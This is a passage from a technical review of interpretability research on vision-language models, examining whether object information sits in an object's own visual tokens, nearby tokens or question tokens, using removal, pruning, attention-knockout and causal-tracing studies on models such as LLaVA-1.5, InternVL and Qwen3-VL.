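Duplication among the object's tokens could explain why gradient scores do worse in both studies. In an invented example, a model answers "Yes" if its score is at least 0.5. A dog covers 12 tokens, which add 1 to the score in total as long as at least one remains. Three background tokens each add a separate 0.1, so the intact image scores 1.3.

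Integrated gradients scales up all 12 dog tokens together as it moves from the neutral input to the real one. Their combined contribution reaches its limit of 1 a twelfth of the way along, after which their gradients are zero. Each dog token therefore receives a score of 1/12, or 0.083, which is less than the 0.1 of each background token. Overwriting the 12 tokens with the highest scores removes the three background tokens and nine of the dog tokens. The three remaining dog tokens keep the model's score at 1.0, and it still answers "Yes". Overwriting all 12 dog tokens lowers the score to 0.3, and the answer changes to "No".

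Gradient scores can therefore mislead researchers about which tokens a model needs. The model may be able to identify a dog without a patch of lawn that scored high, and may fail without the dog's own tokens even if they scored low. The scores can still help researchers find tokens that affect the answer, but they have to remove a whole group of tokens to find out whether the model needs that group.

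Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CausalPrune*, distrust such scores for a different reason, arguing that attention weights and plain gradients also reflect associations from the training data. In their example, a model is asked for the colour of a car on a beach, and the beach gets a high attention-based score because cars and beaches often appear together. But once the model and image are fixed, a gradient does measure the effect of a very small change to a token. The problem is that this effect is a poor guide to what happens when many tokens are removed completely. Their proposed score also corrects a gradient for each token separately, so duplicates could distort it too.

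Neither removal study reports how many of the tokens chosen using gradients lay on the object. If most of them did, the comparison is mainly between part of an object and the whole object, and provides little evidence about the background.

### A background block of the same size and shape

Even the largest random removal left more than half of the background in place. If background tokens duplicate one another as the object's tokens do, the remaining ones may have supplied whatever context the model needed. The background could therefore matter for identification even though random removal caused only small losses.

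Random tokens are also scattered, while an object's tokens form a solid block. If 8% of the tokens are overwritten at random, each overwritten token still has about seven of its eight neighbours intact on average, and the encoder may have copied much of the token's content into those neighbours. In a solid block of 7 by 7 tokens, the 25 interior tokens have no intact neighbours. Overwriting a block also puts many identical vectors side by side, which the random control does not reproduce.

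A fairer control would overwrite a block of background of the same size and shape in the same image. A researcher could choose this block by shifting the object's token positions to another part of the grid. For the earlier example of an object in columns 7–9 and rows 10–11, shifting eight columns to the right gives columns 15–17 of the same rows. The block must not touch the object or its ring. It should also avoid the blank strips that padding adds above and below the photograph, because removing blank tokens would make the control too easy. Averaging over several positions would reduce the influence of the contents of any one.

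Neither removal study includes a background block as a control. If removing one lowered accuracy by one or two points, as removing scattered tokens did, the large losses would clearly depend on removing tokens at the object's location. If it lowered accuracy by 15 points, a good part of the loss attributed to missing evidence would come from the gap in the image. Removing a block could also lower accuracy by taking away useful context, so researchers would need to compare blocks near the object with blocks further away.

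### Keeping only the object's tokens

The opposite experiment removes the whole background and keeps only the object, to test whether the object's tokens are sufficient for identifying it. Overwriting the object's tokens cannot show this. Neither removal study ran this experiment. Neo and colleagues stopped the model's final position from reading the background tokens, but those tokens stayed in the input.

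The closest test comes from *Look at Where You Think* (2026), which studies models that write out their reasoning before they answer. After the encoder had processed the full image, the researchers deleted all visual tokens outside a box around the relevant object or objects and left the remaining tokens at their original positions. The questions came from V\*, which tests fine detail, and TreeBench, where many questions involve relations between several objects.

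| Visual tokens given to the language model | Accuracy on both benchmarks |
|---|---|
| All | 60.1% |
| Only those in the box | 60.7% |
| An equally large control set | 38.0% |

Overall, the models did as well with only the tokens in the box as with the full image, and far better than with the same number of other tokens. Removing the object's tokens can't rule out that half of the evidence is in those tokens and half in the background, with neither half useful alone. This result is evidence against that possibility.

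However, the average combines gains and losses. Without the background, accuracy fell by 6.3 points on V\* and rose by 4.5 on TreeBench. A smaller model, Qwen2.5-VL with 3 billion parameters, lost 9.9 points on V\*. On another set of 499 computer-generated scenes with small objects, accuracy rose by 16.8 points. The background seems to provide useful context for some questions and distract the model on others, so a result near zero doesn't mean that the background had no effect.

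The test also differs from object identification. A box usually includes some background in its corners. The questions typically ask for a detail or a relation, which requires more than recognizing the object. And the encoder processed the full image, so the tokens in the box may have contained information from outside it. The result therefore shows that the tokens at the object's location are often enough to answer the question, but it doesn't show that the object's own pixels are enough.

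Researchers could run a similar test on LLaVA-1.5 by deleting every token outside a dog's outline, keeping the tokens inside it at their original positions, and asking the model to list the objects. The positions alone would reveal the dog's outline, so they would need a control for guesses. For this control, they could keep the same positions but take the tokens from the copy of the image with the dog erased. If the model still listed a dog, it would be relying on the outline or on context.

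### Evidence from token pruning

Developers who prune visual tokens to save computation have repeatedly tested how few a model needs. They usually want to preserve performance across a set of benchmarks, so their results provide only a little evidence about individual objects.

Random pruning supports the idea that an object's tokens duplicate one another. In *Confidence under Visual Token Pruning* (2026), LLaVA-1.5 7B described 500 images in detail using only a random subset of each image's tokens. It mentioned 71.1% of the objects with 128 tokens and 65.0% with 64, or 11% of the image. Keeping 64 random tokens removes every token of a 12-token object about 24% of the time, compared with 5% for 128 tokens. The model therefore seems to need very few tokens from most objects. But about a quarter of the objects it mentioned weren't in the image, so some of the correct mentions are probably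 guesses too.

*Object-Centric Vision Token Pruning for Vision Language Models* (2025) comes closer to a test that keeps only the object. Its method divides the image's tokens into 64 groups and keeps one from each. On LLaVA-1.5, the chosen tokens cluster near the centres of objects, and few lie on sky, water or grass. The model retained most of its performance. The method failed mainly on very small or low-contrast objects, where the chosen token was beside the object. These failures fit the removal results, but this study doesn't show that the objects' tokens alone would have been enough, because the method also keeps some background tokens.

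A pruned model's performance depends heavily on which tokens are kept. *Beyond Attention or Similarity* (2025) found that attention-based methods reduced LLaVA-1.5's performance by more than 25% when they kept 64 tokens. It attributes their poor performance with even fewer tokens to keeping too many near-duplicates. Its own method favours tokens that differ from one another, and the pruned model outperformed the full one on POPE, a benchmark that asks whether particular objects are present in an image. Half of POPE's questions are about absent objects, so a model can improve its score by answering "No" more often, without recognizing more objects.

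Results for other models vary just as much. In *Visual Token Compression Enhances Robustness of MLLMs* (2026), Qwen2.5-VL scored 84.4% on POPE with all its tokens, between 65.4% and 82.2% under four existing compression methods, and 85.0% under the paper's own method. In *RedVTP* (2025), LLaDA-V lost 0.26% of its average accuracy with half of its visual tokens and 4.15% with a quarter. LLaDA-V generates text by filling in masked words instead of writing from left to right. Zheng and colleagues claim comparable performance after pruning up to 94.4% of visual tokens, which would leave LLaVA-1.5 with 32. *Aligning What Vision-Language Models See and Perceive with Adaptive Information Flow* (Liu, Choi and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports stable scores when LLaVA-1.5's text tokens could not attend to the 90% of visual tokens that received the least attention.

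These numbers show that most visual tokens are dispensable for the questions in common benchmarks. They don't show that the dispensable tokens are the background ones, because a good pruning method also drops most of an object's tokens and keeps a few from each part of the scene. Some methods, including the one by Zheng and colleagues, drop tokens gradually as the language model processes them, so a token may pass on its content before it is dropped. To test where the evidence lies with such an experiment, researchers would have to record how many of the remaining tokens fall on the object each question is about.

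## Evidence that lies outside the object's outline

The tokens at an object's location don't hold all the evidence that models use to identify it. After Neo and colleagues removed every token that touched a small object, LLaVA-1.5 kept two-thirds of its correct identifications in descriptions. The three models that Schaumlöffel and colleagues tested still listed 19% to 33% of the larger objects after removal. Removing one ring of neighbouring tokens as well roughly doubled the loss in LLaVA-1.5's descriptions, even though those tokens should contain only background.

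### Five explanations

| Explanation | What it predicts | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The encoder copied information about the object into neighbouring tokens | Ring tokens from the original image help the model more than ring tokens from the object-removed image | Overwrite the object's tokens and take the ring from the object-removed image |
| The outline missed pixels at the object's edge | The ring matters less when the outline is accurate | Widen the outline by a few pixels before selecting tokens |
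| The ring shows helpful context, such as a leash | Ring tokens from either image help equally | The same exchange of rings |
| The model guesses from the whole scene | The model names the object even if no remaining token has taken in anything from it | Overwrite the object's tokens and take all others from the object-removed image |
| A larger overwritten block disturbs the model more | Extra background tokens removed elsewhere do as much harm as the ring | Overwrite the object's tokens and a separate block as large as the ring |

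Copied information, missed edges and nearby context could each explain both the answers that survived the removal of the object's tokens and the effect of overwriting the ring, because the evidence would remain in the ring until the researchers overwrote it. A guess from the scene can explain only the surviving answers, since the ring is a small part of the scene, and a disturbance can explain only the effect of overwriting the ring.

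Another problem with explaining the result by context is that the leash was also visible in the object-removed image, where the model failed to identify the dog. If the filter worked, the leash can only have helped in combination with some remaining trace of the dog.

Missed edges are more plausible than the one-pixel rule suggests, because the rule depends on an accurate outline. In a photograph 640 pixels wide, padded and resized for LLaVA-1.5, each token covers a square about 27 original pixels wide. If an annotator drew the outline of a roughly rectangular object five pixels too tight on every side, the object would extend into an unselected row or column of tokens about 19% of the time on any given side, and more than half the time on at least one side.

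A strip of fur five pixels wide, left outside the outline, would rarely identify a dog by itself. The strip's token could do so if the encoder had copied in information from the rest of the dog, but then the rough outline would be only part of the explanation. Schaumlöffel and colleagues corrected COCO's outlines, and removing the first ring of tokens around the object still lowered accuracy by 8 to 16 points, so rough outlines are probably not the main cause.

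Very few tokens outside an object's outline might be enough to hold information copied from it. In *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?*, Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026) made test images in which an object or a piece of text fits into one patch, and found that a single token often holds an object's identity, colour and shape together. A token beside a dog could hold the same information about the dog, but would have to receive it from other patches.

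Neither team reports removing the ring while leaving the object's tokens in place. If doing so made the model much worse at identifying the object, the ring's context or the overwriting itself would matter. A small loss would be harder to interpret, because the model could use the object's own tokens instead of a copy in the ring.

### Removing pixels and removing tokens

The best argument for copying comes from comparing the two ways of removing an object:

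1. When researchers erase the dog's pixels, the model fails. The background's pixels are therefore not enough for it to identify the dog.
2. When they overwrite the dog's tokens instead, they leave only tokens whose squares contain none of the dog's pixels. The pixels in those squares are the same in both images.
3. If the model still names the dog, the remaining tokens must contain something that the corresponding tokens in the object-removed image lack. Their own pixels are identical, so the difference must have come from the dog's patches, through the encoder's self-attention.

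The first step requires the filter and the evaluation to use the same question. The study by Schaumlöffel and colleagues apparently used different questions for the two, so some of the surviving answers may be guesses.

The argument also assumes that a model is equally likely to guess "dog" whether the dog is removed by inpainting or by replacing its tokens with average ones. But inpainting shows the model an empty lawn, which is evidence that there is no dog. A block of average tokens provides no such evidence, and it may reveal the dog's shape. The model might therefore guess "dog" with the average tokens but not with the inpainted image.

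The noise that Neo and colleagues used also leaves a shape behind, but the encoder mixes that noise into the surrounding tokens, which could suppress a guess that the model would otherwise have made.

The second step fails if the mask doesn't line up with the token grid or if the inpainter changes pixels beyond the outline.

Researchers could close most of these gaps by combining tokens from the two images. They would put average tokens at the object's location in both runs, but take the surrounding tokens from the original image in one run and from the object-removed image in the other. With $A$ for the share of objects that the model identifies, the quantity of interest is

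$$\Delta = A(\text{original surroundings}) - A(\text{object-removed surroundings}).$$

Both runs have the same scene and the same hole, so neither context nor the hole's shape could cause a difference between them. A positive $\Delta$ would show that the surrounding tokens contained information from the object's patches. Exchanging only the ring would show how much of that information is in the ring. Neither team reports this test.

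### How many surviving answers need copying

Without that test, it is unclear how many of the surviving answers on COCO were guesses. The models listed 27% to 45% of the objects that Schaumlöffel and colleagues had erased. If those rates apply to the 2,248 objects in the removal test, guesses could account for all of the 19% to 33% of answers that survived.

If the rates come from all 6,403 objects, they were probably lower for the objects that the filter kept, but the researchers don't report how much lower. If the rate for those objects was 10%, guesses could explain most of the objects that the two LLaVA models still named after two rings were overwritten (11% and 13%), and about half of those that InternVL named (21%). If it was zero, all of these answers would require information from outside the overwritten area.

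The effect of removing the two rings is better evidence, because a model guessing from the whole scene should usually give the same answer without them. Removing them lowered accuracy by a further 9 points in LLaVA-1.5 7B, 19 in the 13B version and 12 in InternVL. Unless the larger hole itself caused the failures, between 38% and 60% of the answers that were still correct without the object's tokens depended on something close to the outline.

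The argument is stronger for LLaVA-Phi on small objects, where Neo and colleagues seem to have filtered the images separately for each question. The model still answered "Yes" for about 349 of 488 objects with the object's tokens removed, but for only 66 when one ring of tokens around them was removed too. Removing 40 random tokens caused no losses on this question, so the only remaining alternative to evidence in the ring is that removing a solid block of tokens itself disrupts the model.

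### An encoder trained to keep information in place

Removing pixels and removing tokens would have the same effect if an encoder never moved information between patches. Covert, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Locality Alignment Improves Vision-Language Models*, trained encoders towards this goal by minimizing

$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert h\big(m(g(x))\big) - f\big(m(x)\big)\big\rVert^2 .$$

Here $x$ is an image and $m$ removes a random set of patches. The original encoder $f$ receives the image without those patches. The encoder in training, $g$, receives the whole image, and $m$ then removes the corresponding vectors from its output. A small transformer $h$ is trained to reproduce the output of $f$ from the vectors that remain. If $g$ had copied information about a dog into the vectors for the lawn, $h$ would still receive that information when the dog's patches were removed, but $f$ would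 not. Covert and colleagues therefore expected the training to discourage such leaks between patches.

The researchers tested the result by training classifiers to predict which COCO categories occur in each patch. For a mid-sized CLIP encoder, average recall rose from 44.6% to 46.3%. In their example images, a CLIP encoder of the type that LLaVA-1.5 uses could not tell where certain objects were, and training corrected this. But the classifiers were small transformers that could combine information from several patches, so the scores don't show how much information each patch's vector contains by itself.

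Covert and colleagues also built LLaVA-style models with the retrained encoders, and most benchmark results improved, especially on spatial questions. These models would allow a direct test of whether copying causes the ring effect. If it does, the ring should matter less with a retrained encoder than with the original. The models use the transformer $h$ as their adapter, which mixes information across patches again, so researchers would have to overwrite the vectors before the adapter.

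### What patch vectors contain about the rest of the image

*LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations* (Takishita, Gala and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence of mixing in CLIP. The researchers studied 2,840 body parts of animals and people in 567 images. To test whether LLaVA's internal vectors identified a part such as a cat's ear, they used the logit lens, which converts each of the ear's visual tokens inside the language model into a ranking of words. They scored the highest rank that "ear" reached in any of those tokens on a logarithmic scale. With nothing blocked, the average score was around 0.8 or higher, where 0.8 corresponds roughly to eighth place in a vocabulary of 32,000.

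They then blocked attention between the part and the rest of the image:

- Blocking it in the language model alone lowered the scores only slightly, so the part's tokens already contained most of what was needed.
- Blocking it in both the encoder and the language model lowered the scores sharply. Most of what identified the part must therefore have reached its patches from elsewhere in the image, through the encoder.
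- Blocking it in the encoder alone did much less harm than blocking both, because the language model could rebuild much of the missing information. LLaVA-1.5 13B recovered more than the smaller models did.

CLIP therefore moves useful information between patches. But in this experiment the information moved into patches showing part of an animal, probably mostly from the rest of the same animal, which had to fill at least 20% of the image. Takishita and colleagues didn't measure whether the patches showing the grass around the animal also gained information about it.

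The language model might also still identify a dog by combining weak traces of it from several tokens around the removed ones. This could explain why LLaVA-1.5 13B's advantage over the 7B version nearly disappeared once both had also lost two rings of surrounding tokens, although two models are too few to establish it.

In *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025) give a reason to expect more sharing within an object than across its outline. They trained a classifier to decide from two patch vectors whether the patches belong to the same object. Always answering "different" would be right 72.6% of the time. The classifier was right 82.9% of the time with vectors from a large CLIP encoder and 90.2% with vectors from DINOv2-Large, making 38% and 64% fewer errors, respectively, than always answering "different".

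Li and colleagues also found that this signal guides attention. Patches of a dog would then attend mainly to other patches of the dog, which could explain why half of an object's tokens are usually enough to identify it. CLIP's signal is weaker, so its patches have more room to attend across the object's outline.

Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, found that the probability of recognizing two patches as parts of one object falls roughly exponentially as the distance between them grows, then levels off above zero. If attention follows this pattern, tokens at opposite ends of a bus would share less information than neighbouring ones. Singal's comparison across layers used DINOv2 and its successor DINOv3, so the distances may differ in CLIP.

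One result suggests that CLIP's patch vectors contain little about their surroundings. *Generating metamers of human scene understanding* (2026) compares CLIP and DINOv2 as encoders for a system that generates images from patch vectors. It finds that CLIP's vectors seem to hold the same limited information however much the input is blurred, while DINOv2's capture more of the context. But generating an image takes much more detail than naming a dog, so a vector could be useless for drawing the neighbouring patch and still show that a dog is nearby.

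High-norm tokens may also hold copies of information about the object. Fan and colleagues doubt this because these tokens were almost identical across images, with a cosine similarity above 0.99, and removing them from LLaVA-1.5's input left its benchmark average unchanged. However, Luo and colleagues could name the main object from such tokens most of the time.

The two findings are compatible. If every vector has a shared part of length 10 and an image-specific part of length 1, all at right angles to each other, the similarity between images is 100/101, or 0.99. A classifier could still use the image-specific part. It is unknown whether the language model uses it when an object's own tokens are missing.

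Inside the language model, a background token can contain information that didn't come from the encoder. Neo and colleagues found that background tokens in a photograph of apples seemed to encode the number of apples. When they overwrote those tokens at the input, the number still appeared at the same positions in later layers, and the description didn't change. The language model had apparently added the number itself.

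### A causal-tracing study that seems to disagree

Kumar S, Bhatt and Singh (2026), in *Where To Look?*, conclude that the visual tokens with the greatest effect on a model often lie outside the object in question. They gave CLIP an image and a phrase such as "the lady with the blue shirt", and recorded the similarity score $s$ in three runs: with the clean image, with a corrupted image, and with the corrupted image after restoring one token's vector at one layer from the clean run. The token's causal effect is the share of the lost similarity that it restores:

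$$\Gamma = \frac{s_{\text{patched}} - s_{\text{corrupted}}}{s_{\text{clean}} - s_{\text{corrupted}}}.$$

They compared a token's effect, $\Gamma$, with the overlap between its patch and a box around the target. They measured overlap as intersection over union, the area the two share divided by the total area they cover. Across 100 samples, the correlation between effect and overlap was only 0.062. It stayed low in every layer but rose slightly in the later ones. In six larger models, including LLaVA-1.5 and InternVL, it was between −0.02 and 0.09, whether they corrupted the images with blur or with a diffusion model's noise.

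The overlap measure makes these correlations hard to interpret. A patch that lies entirely inside a box the size of 20 patches has an overlap of only 1/20, or 0.05. Kumar S and colleagues cite a token with a strong effect (0.718) and an overlap of 0.049, but this token could be entirely inside the target. They also mention influential tokens with no overlap, which are better evidence for their conclusion.

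The correlation would be low even with perfect localization if only a few of the object's tokens had an effect. Suppose that a box contains $n$ of an image's 576 tokens, that $k$ of those $n$ have the same positive effect, and that no other token has any. The correlation is then

$$r = \sqrt{\frac{k\,(576-n)}{n\,(576-k)}}.$$

For a single influential token in a box of 100 tokens, this gives 0.09, which is as high as any correlation in the study. For a box of 20, it gives 0.22.

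Another measure suggests that influential tokens in LLaVA-1.5 do tend to lie on the target. It appears to count how many of the ten tokens with the strongest effects are also among the ten that overlap the target most. The average is 2.0 with diffusion noise and 1.8 with blur, while choosing ten of the 576 tokens at random would give 0.17. The average for InternVL is below 0.1, so the models may differ, although the average expected by chance is also lower for models with more tokens.

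The study also measures something different from the removal test, because restoring a token shows whether that token alone can bring back part of a score, not whether the model needs it. Matching a phrase to a whole image is a different task from naming an object. Kumar S and colleagues don't explain which score replaces CLIP's similarity in models that generate text, and they call the evidence from the larger models preliminary. This evidence gives some reason to think that influential information can lie outside an object, but it doesn't outweigh the large losses from overwriting the object's own tokens.

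### What "localized" can mean

Neo and colleagues describe object information as "highly localized". The removal results support this if "localized" means concentrated near the object.

A region that extends about one token beyond the object fits the losses better than the outline alone, so the results don't support the stricter claim that all the information lies inside the outline. It is still unclear how much of the evidence in the extra margin comes from copying. The information about the dog also isn't confined to one token, because the object's tokens repeat much of it.

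## How the language model reads the object's tokens

Overwriting the object's tokens before the language model's first layer shows that the model depends on them, but not when it uses them or how their content reaches the answer. The model predicts each new word from the vector at the last position of its input, called the final token here. The final token can read the object's tokens directly, or it can get their content indirectly from question tokens and later visual tokens that have read them. Overwriting the object's tokens blocks all of these routes at once.

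### Blocking one route at a time

Attention knockout sets the mask entry $M_{rc}$ to minus infinity, which stops only token $r$ from reading token $c$, in all layers or in chosen ones. Researchers can therefore block one route at a time, and the routes that stay open depend on which reading tokens they choose.

| Intervention | How the object's tokens can still affect the answer |
|---|---|
| The final token can't read the object's tokens | Through the question's tokens and later visual tokens |
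| No token after the image can read them | Through later visual tokens |
| The object's tokens are overwritten at the input | Not at all |

In all three cases, the other visual tokens keep whatever the encoder copied into them.

It is easy to swap $r$ and $c$ without noticing. The swapped code blocks the image tokens from reading the question, which they could never do anyway because the question comes later. The block therefore changes nothing, and the route from the image to the question wrongly seems unimportant. Researchers can check for this mistake by blocking every later token from reading any visual token, which should make the model fail.

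### Stopping the final token from reading the object

Neo and colleagues used knockout on LLaVA-1.5 with their 100 hand-picked questions. Since the answer starts with "It is a", the final token was the "a" just before the object's name. They applied knockout to about ten layers at a time and then to all layers. In the table, 1.00 means no loss and 0.00 means every answer was wrong.

| Tokens the final token can't read | Layers 1–10 | 5–14 | 11–20 | 15–24 | 21–31 | All |
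|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.82 |
| Object and one ring | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Object and two rings | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.68 |
| All visual tokens except the object and one ring | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.82 |

The final token apparently reads the object mainly in the second half of the network. Blocking this reading in the first ten layers had no effect, while blocking it in layers 15–24 had the largest effect of any window. The exact peak is uncertain, because 0.82 and 0.90 differ by only about seven questions if the values are shares of roughly 90 answers. Blocking all layers did more damage than blocking any one window, so the final token can probably make up for a blocked window by reading the object in other layers.

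Here too, blocking the first ring along with the object lowered performance, from 0.82 to 0.67. Blocking the second ring as well made no further difference.

Blocking the background tokens gives a different pattern, with a large effect only in the first ten layers. Neo and colleagues conclude that the model takes in context early. But blocking these tokens, which number more than 500, also shifts the final token's attention to the few that remain, and that shift may cause some of the effect.

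They also tested a hypothesis that they attribute to Basu and colleagues (2024), that the language model first gathers a summary of the image in the last row of visual tokens. When they stopped this row from reading any other visual token, performance stayed at 1.00 in every window of layers and with all layers blocked, so the model doesn't need to build such a summary to answer these questions. The model could still have used a summary that the encoder had already placed there, because the other tokens could still read the last row.

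### Comparing knockout with overwriting

Neo and colleagues used the same question set for both methods, so we can compare how much performance remained.

| Tokens | Correct answers left after overwriting at the input | Performance left when the final token can't read them in any layer |
|---|---|---|
| Object | 67% | 0.82 |
| Object and one ring | 13% | 0.67 |
| Object and two rings | 8% | 0.68 |

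With one ring included, the gap is 54 points. This suggests that much of the object's information can reach the answer through intermediate tokens. If the final token had to read the object's tokens directly, blocking it from doing so should do about as much damage as overwriting them.

The two columns don't measure quite the same thing, however. Neo and colleagues recorded both accuracy and the probability of the correct word under knockout, and the caption doesn't make clear which one the table shows. The block of average vectors may also cause some errors itself, while knockout adds no unfamiliar vectors. The gap could therefore overstate how much information travels through other tokens.

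### Why two studies point to different layers

Schaumlöffel and colleagues stopped every token after the image from reading the object's tokens, four layers at a time. In both LLaVA models, blocking the early to middle layers did the most damage, and blocking later layers had little effect. In InternVL, blocking the middle to later layers did the most damage.

For LLaVA, this seems to contradict Neo and colleagues, who found the largest effect in the middle to late layers. But they blocked only the final token from reading the object. Both results make sense if the question's tokens read the object early and the final token reads it later. Blocking only the final token then has its effect late, because the question's tokens can still read the object. If they are blocked too, the effect comes early, because by the later layers they already hold the information about the object.

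It is less clear which layers matter for identification than for questions about an object's position. In an appendix caption, Schaumlöffel and colleagues call classification "largely stable" when they block single layers or groups of six. In the main text, however, they write that blocking several layers together made the effect stronger, particularly for classification. They conclude that the model accumulates information about the object over several layers. This would explain why blocking a few layers has a limited effect.

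They also looked for individual attention heads that carry the information. For 50 images, they ran the model once on the original and once on the object-removed copy, then transferred one head's activations at the prompt's tokens from the first run to the second. Each head's score is the mediation fraction,

$$\mathrm{MF} = \frac{P_{\text{removed}} - P_{\text{patched}}}{P_{\text{removed}} - P_{\text{original}}},$$

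where $P$ is the perplexity of the correct answer, which for a single token is one divided by its probability. Most heads scored near zero. In LLaVA, the others were mostly in layers 11–16, and in InternVL the dominant heads were in layers 16–22. Perplexity can make a head look more important than it is. Suppose the probability of "Yes" is 0.8 with the object and 0.2 without it, and one head raises it from 0.2 to 0.5. The head has restored half of the lost probability, but its score is (5 − 2)/(5 − 1.25), or 0.8. Schaumlöffel and colleagues then switched off the highest-scoring heads, but they report only the effect on localization. For identification, their results therefore show that a few heads can pass on relevant information, but not that the model needs those heads.

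### Question tokens as carriers of image information

If the question's tokens read the object first, blocking them from doing so should have its own effect. Zhang, Yadav and colleagues tested this in *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*, using four LLaVA models and six types of question about everyday photographs. They blocked this reading in nine neighbouring layers at a time and measured the relative change in the probability of the correct answer. For instance, a 60% fall from 0.9 leaves a probability of 0.36, so the model may still answer correctly.

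In LLaVA-1.5 13B, which has 40 layers, they found this sequence:

- Stopping the question from reading the image lowered the probability by an average of about 60% in roughly the first four layers. Most of this drop came from patches outside the objects that the question was about.
- A smaller drop followed around layer 10, averaging about 21% in four of the six question types. This one came mainly from the relevant objects' patches.
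- In the middle layers, stopping the final token from reading the question lowered the probability by up to about 30%. Stopping it from reading the image had almost no effect in most question types.

Soon after the question's tokens had received information from the image, the correct word's probability at the final position rose from near zero to between 20% and 70%. This order supports the explanation for the disagreement about layers. It also suggests that the question's tokens play a larger role than the results of Neo and colleagues indicate.

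Neo and colleagues describe their model inconsistently, but Zhang and colleagues' layer counts also help to identify it. The 7B version of LLaVA-1.5 has 32 layers. Neo and colleagues' last window ends at layer 31, and in another experiment they count 33 sets of vectors, which fits 32 layers plus the input. They therefore almost certainly used the 7B version, so the later study's 7B results are the right ones to compare with theirs.

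Question tokens can even carry enough information for a rough description. In *What's in the Image?*, Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel (2024) asked InternVL2-76B, a much larger model with 80 layers, to describe 80 COCO photographs. They had another language model compare the objects in each new description with those in InternVL2's original description. The F1 score combines the share of the original objects that the new description keeps with the share of the new description's objects that were in the original. Because the comparison is imprecise, even a nearly unchanged description scores only about 0.8.

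When the generated words couldn't read the image in any layer, F1 was 0.4. In one example, the model still described a black cat in a white sink, using only the visual information in the prompt's tokens, but it left out the faucet, the toothpaste and several other things. Identifying small objects, like those in Neo and colleagues' study, may therefore depend more on reading the image directly than identifying a picture's main subject does.

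When the prompt's tokens couldn't attend to the image, F1 was zero, even though the generated tokens still could. Kaduri and colleagues take this as evidence that the prompt's tokens hold an essential description of the image. But in their examples, the model apologized rather than naming wrong objects, and in one case added that it had no access to visual content. Perhaps the prompt's tokens have to encode that an image is present before the model will describe it, even if the names of the objects come from elsewhere.

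Access to the image in the middle layers alone was almost enough to identify the object. When the image was blocked outside layers 20–40, F1 stayed between 0.75 and 0.81, regardless of which tokens were blocked. In layers 30–40, a word's attention peaked on the object it named, or within one token of it, in 73% of cases.

### The route a model uses and the route it can fall back on

Knockout shows whether a model can answer correctly without a route, but not whether the model normally uses it. In *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026) distinguished between these by giving a model conflicting information. They paired photographs for which the same question from Neo and colleagues' set, such as "What is the person holding?", has different answers.

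Suppose one photograph shows a person holding a banana and another shows a person holding a cup. The researchers run the model on the banana photograph, but in every layer they replace the vectors of the question's tokens with those computed for the cup photograph. The model has taken the name from the visual tokens if it answers "banana", and from the question's tokens if it answers "cup".

Qwen3-VL-4B, a newer open model, gave the answer that matched the visual tokens in 59 of 61 pairs. But the question's tokens also contained the answer. When Salazar and colleagues replaced the photograph with random noise and inserted the question's vectors from the original run, the model was right 82% of the time, compared with 92% when they used a black image instead of noise.

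Blocking the final token from reading any visual tokens also didn't reduce accuracy, which rose by 1.4 points, or two of the 146 photographs. The model normally reads the object directly, but it can get the information through the question's tokens when the direct route is blocked. Some of the 54-point gap in Neo and colleagues' results may therefore come from a backup route that LLaVA-1.5 hardly uses when nothing is blocked. Overwriting the object's tokens at the input avoids this problem because it removes their information from both routes.

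Qwen3-VL-4B took more of the object's identity from the text tokens when the prompt listed the permitted answers. This could help explain why Zhang and colleagues found such a strong route through the question, since three of their six question types offer two options. The effect may also apply to Schaumlöffel and colleagues' results, because their prompt lists every category in the dataset.

The reading that Salazar and colleagues found may not be entirely direct. When patching, they never replaced the vectors of the special tokens that mark the parts of a conversation. These tokens can also read the image and pass information to the final token, which would look like direct reading in their results.

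The results for LLaVA-1.5 7B are harder to explain. Salazar and colleagues also tested recognition with 400 computer-generated pictures, each containing one of four shapes. The table shows accuracy when they blocked a route in all layers.

| Model | No image | Final token can't read image | Question can't read image | Final token can't read question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 24.5% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
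| InternVL3.5-4B | 26.5% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 24.5% | 99.5% | 24.5% | 83.5% |

When its question tokens couldn't read the image, LLaVA did no better than without an image, even though its final token could still read every visual token. In Salazar and colleagues' patching experiments, however, replacing the question's vectors did not change which object the model recognized, and they report the same overall pattern for LLaVA as for the other models.

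The two results are compatible if LLaVA's question tokens need to attend to the image for some reason other than carrying the shape's name. For example, what the final token attends to in the image may depend on what it has received from the question. A similar explanation would fit the apologies in Kaduri and colleagues' experiment. Knockout may also disturb LLaVA more than the other models. Either way, a large loss under knockout doesn't prove that the blocked route carries the object's identity.

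In Neo and colleagues' test, LLaVA-1.5 lost about a third of its performance when its final token couldn't read the object and its ring but could read the rest of the image. Yet it lost almost nothing in the test where the final token couldn't read any visual tokens. This may be because recognizing one of four shapes on a white background is easier than naming a small object in a photograph. But blocking fewer tokens could also do more harm. If the final token can still read the bed but not the dog on it, the bed's tokens may compete with the information about the dog in the question's tokens. Blocking the whole image would remove that competition.

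Researchers could test this on Neo and colleagues' questions by stopping the final token from reading any visual token. If performance rose above 0.67, competition from the background would be part of the explanation.

### Models that use a single relay token

In some models, most of the information about an image passes through one token. *The Narrow Gate* (Serra, Ortu and colleagues, 2024) studied Chameleon and Emu3, which were trained from scratch on images and text and can generate both. These models use a special token to mark the end of an image. The researchers stopped the text from reading either this token or all of the image's own tokens, and compared the results with those for LLaVA-OneVision, a later relative of LLaVA-1.5.

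| Model and task | Nothing blocked | End-of-image token blocked | All image tokens blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon-7B, COCO captions | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.27 |
| Chameleon-7B, questions | 0.51 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Emu3, COCO captions | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.54 |
| Emu3, questions | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| LLaVA-OneVision, COCO captions | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.01 |
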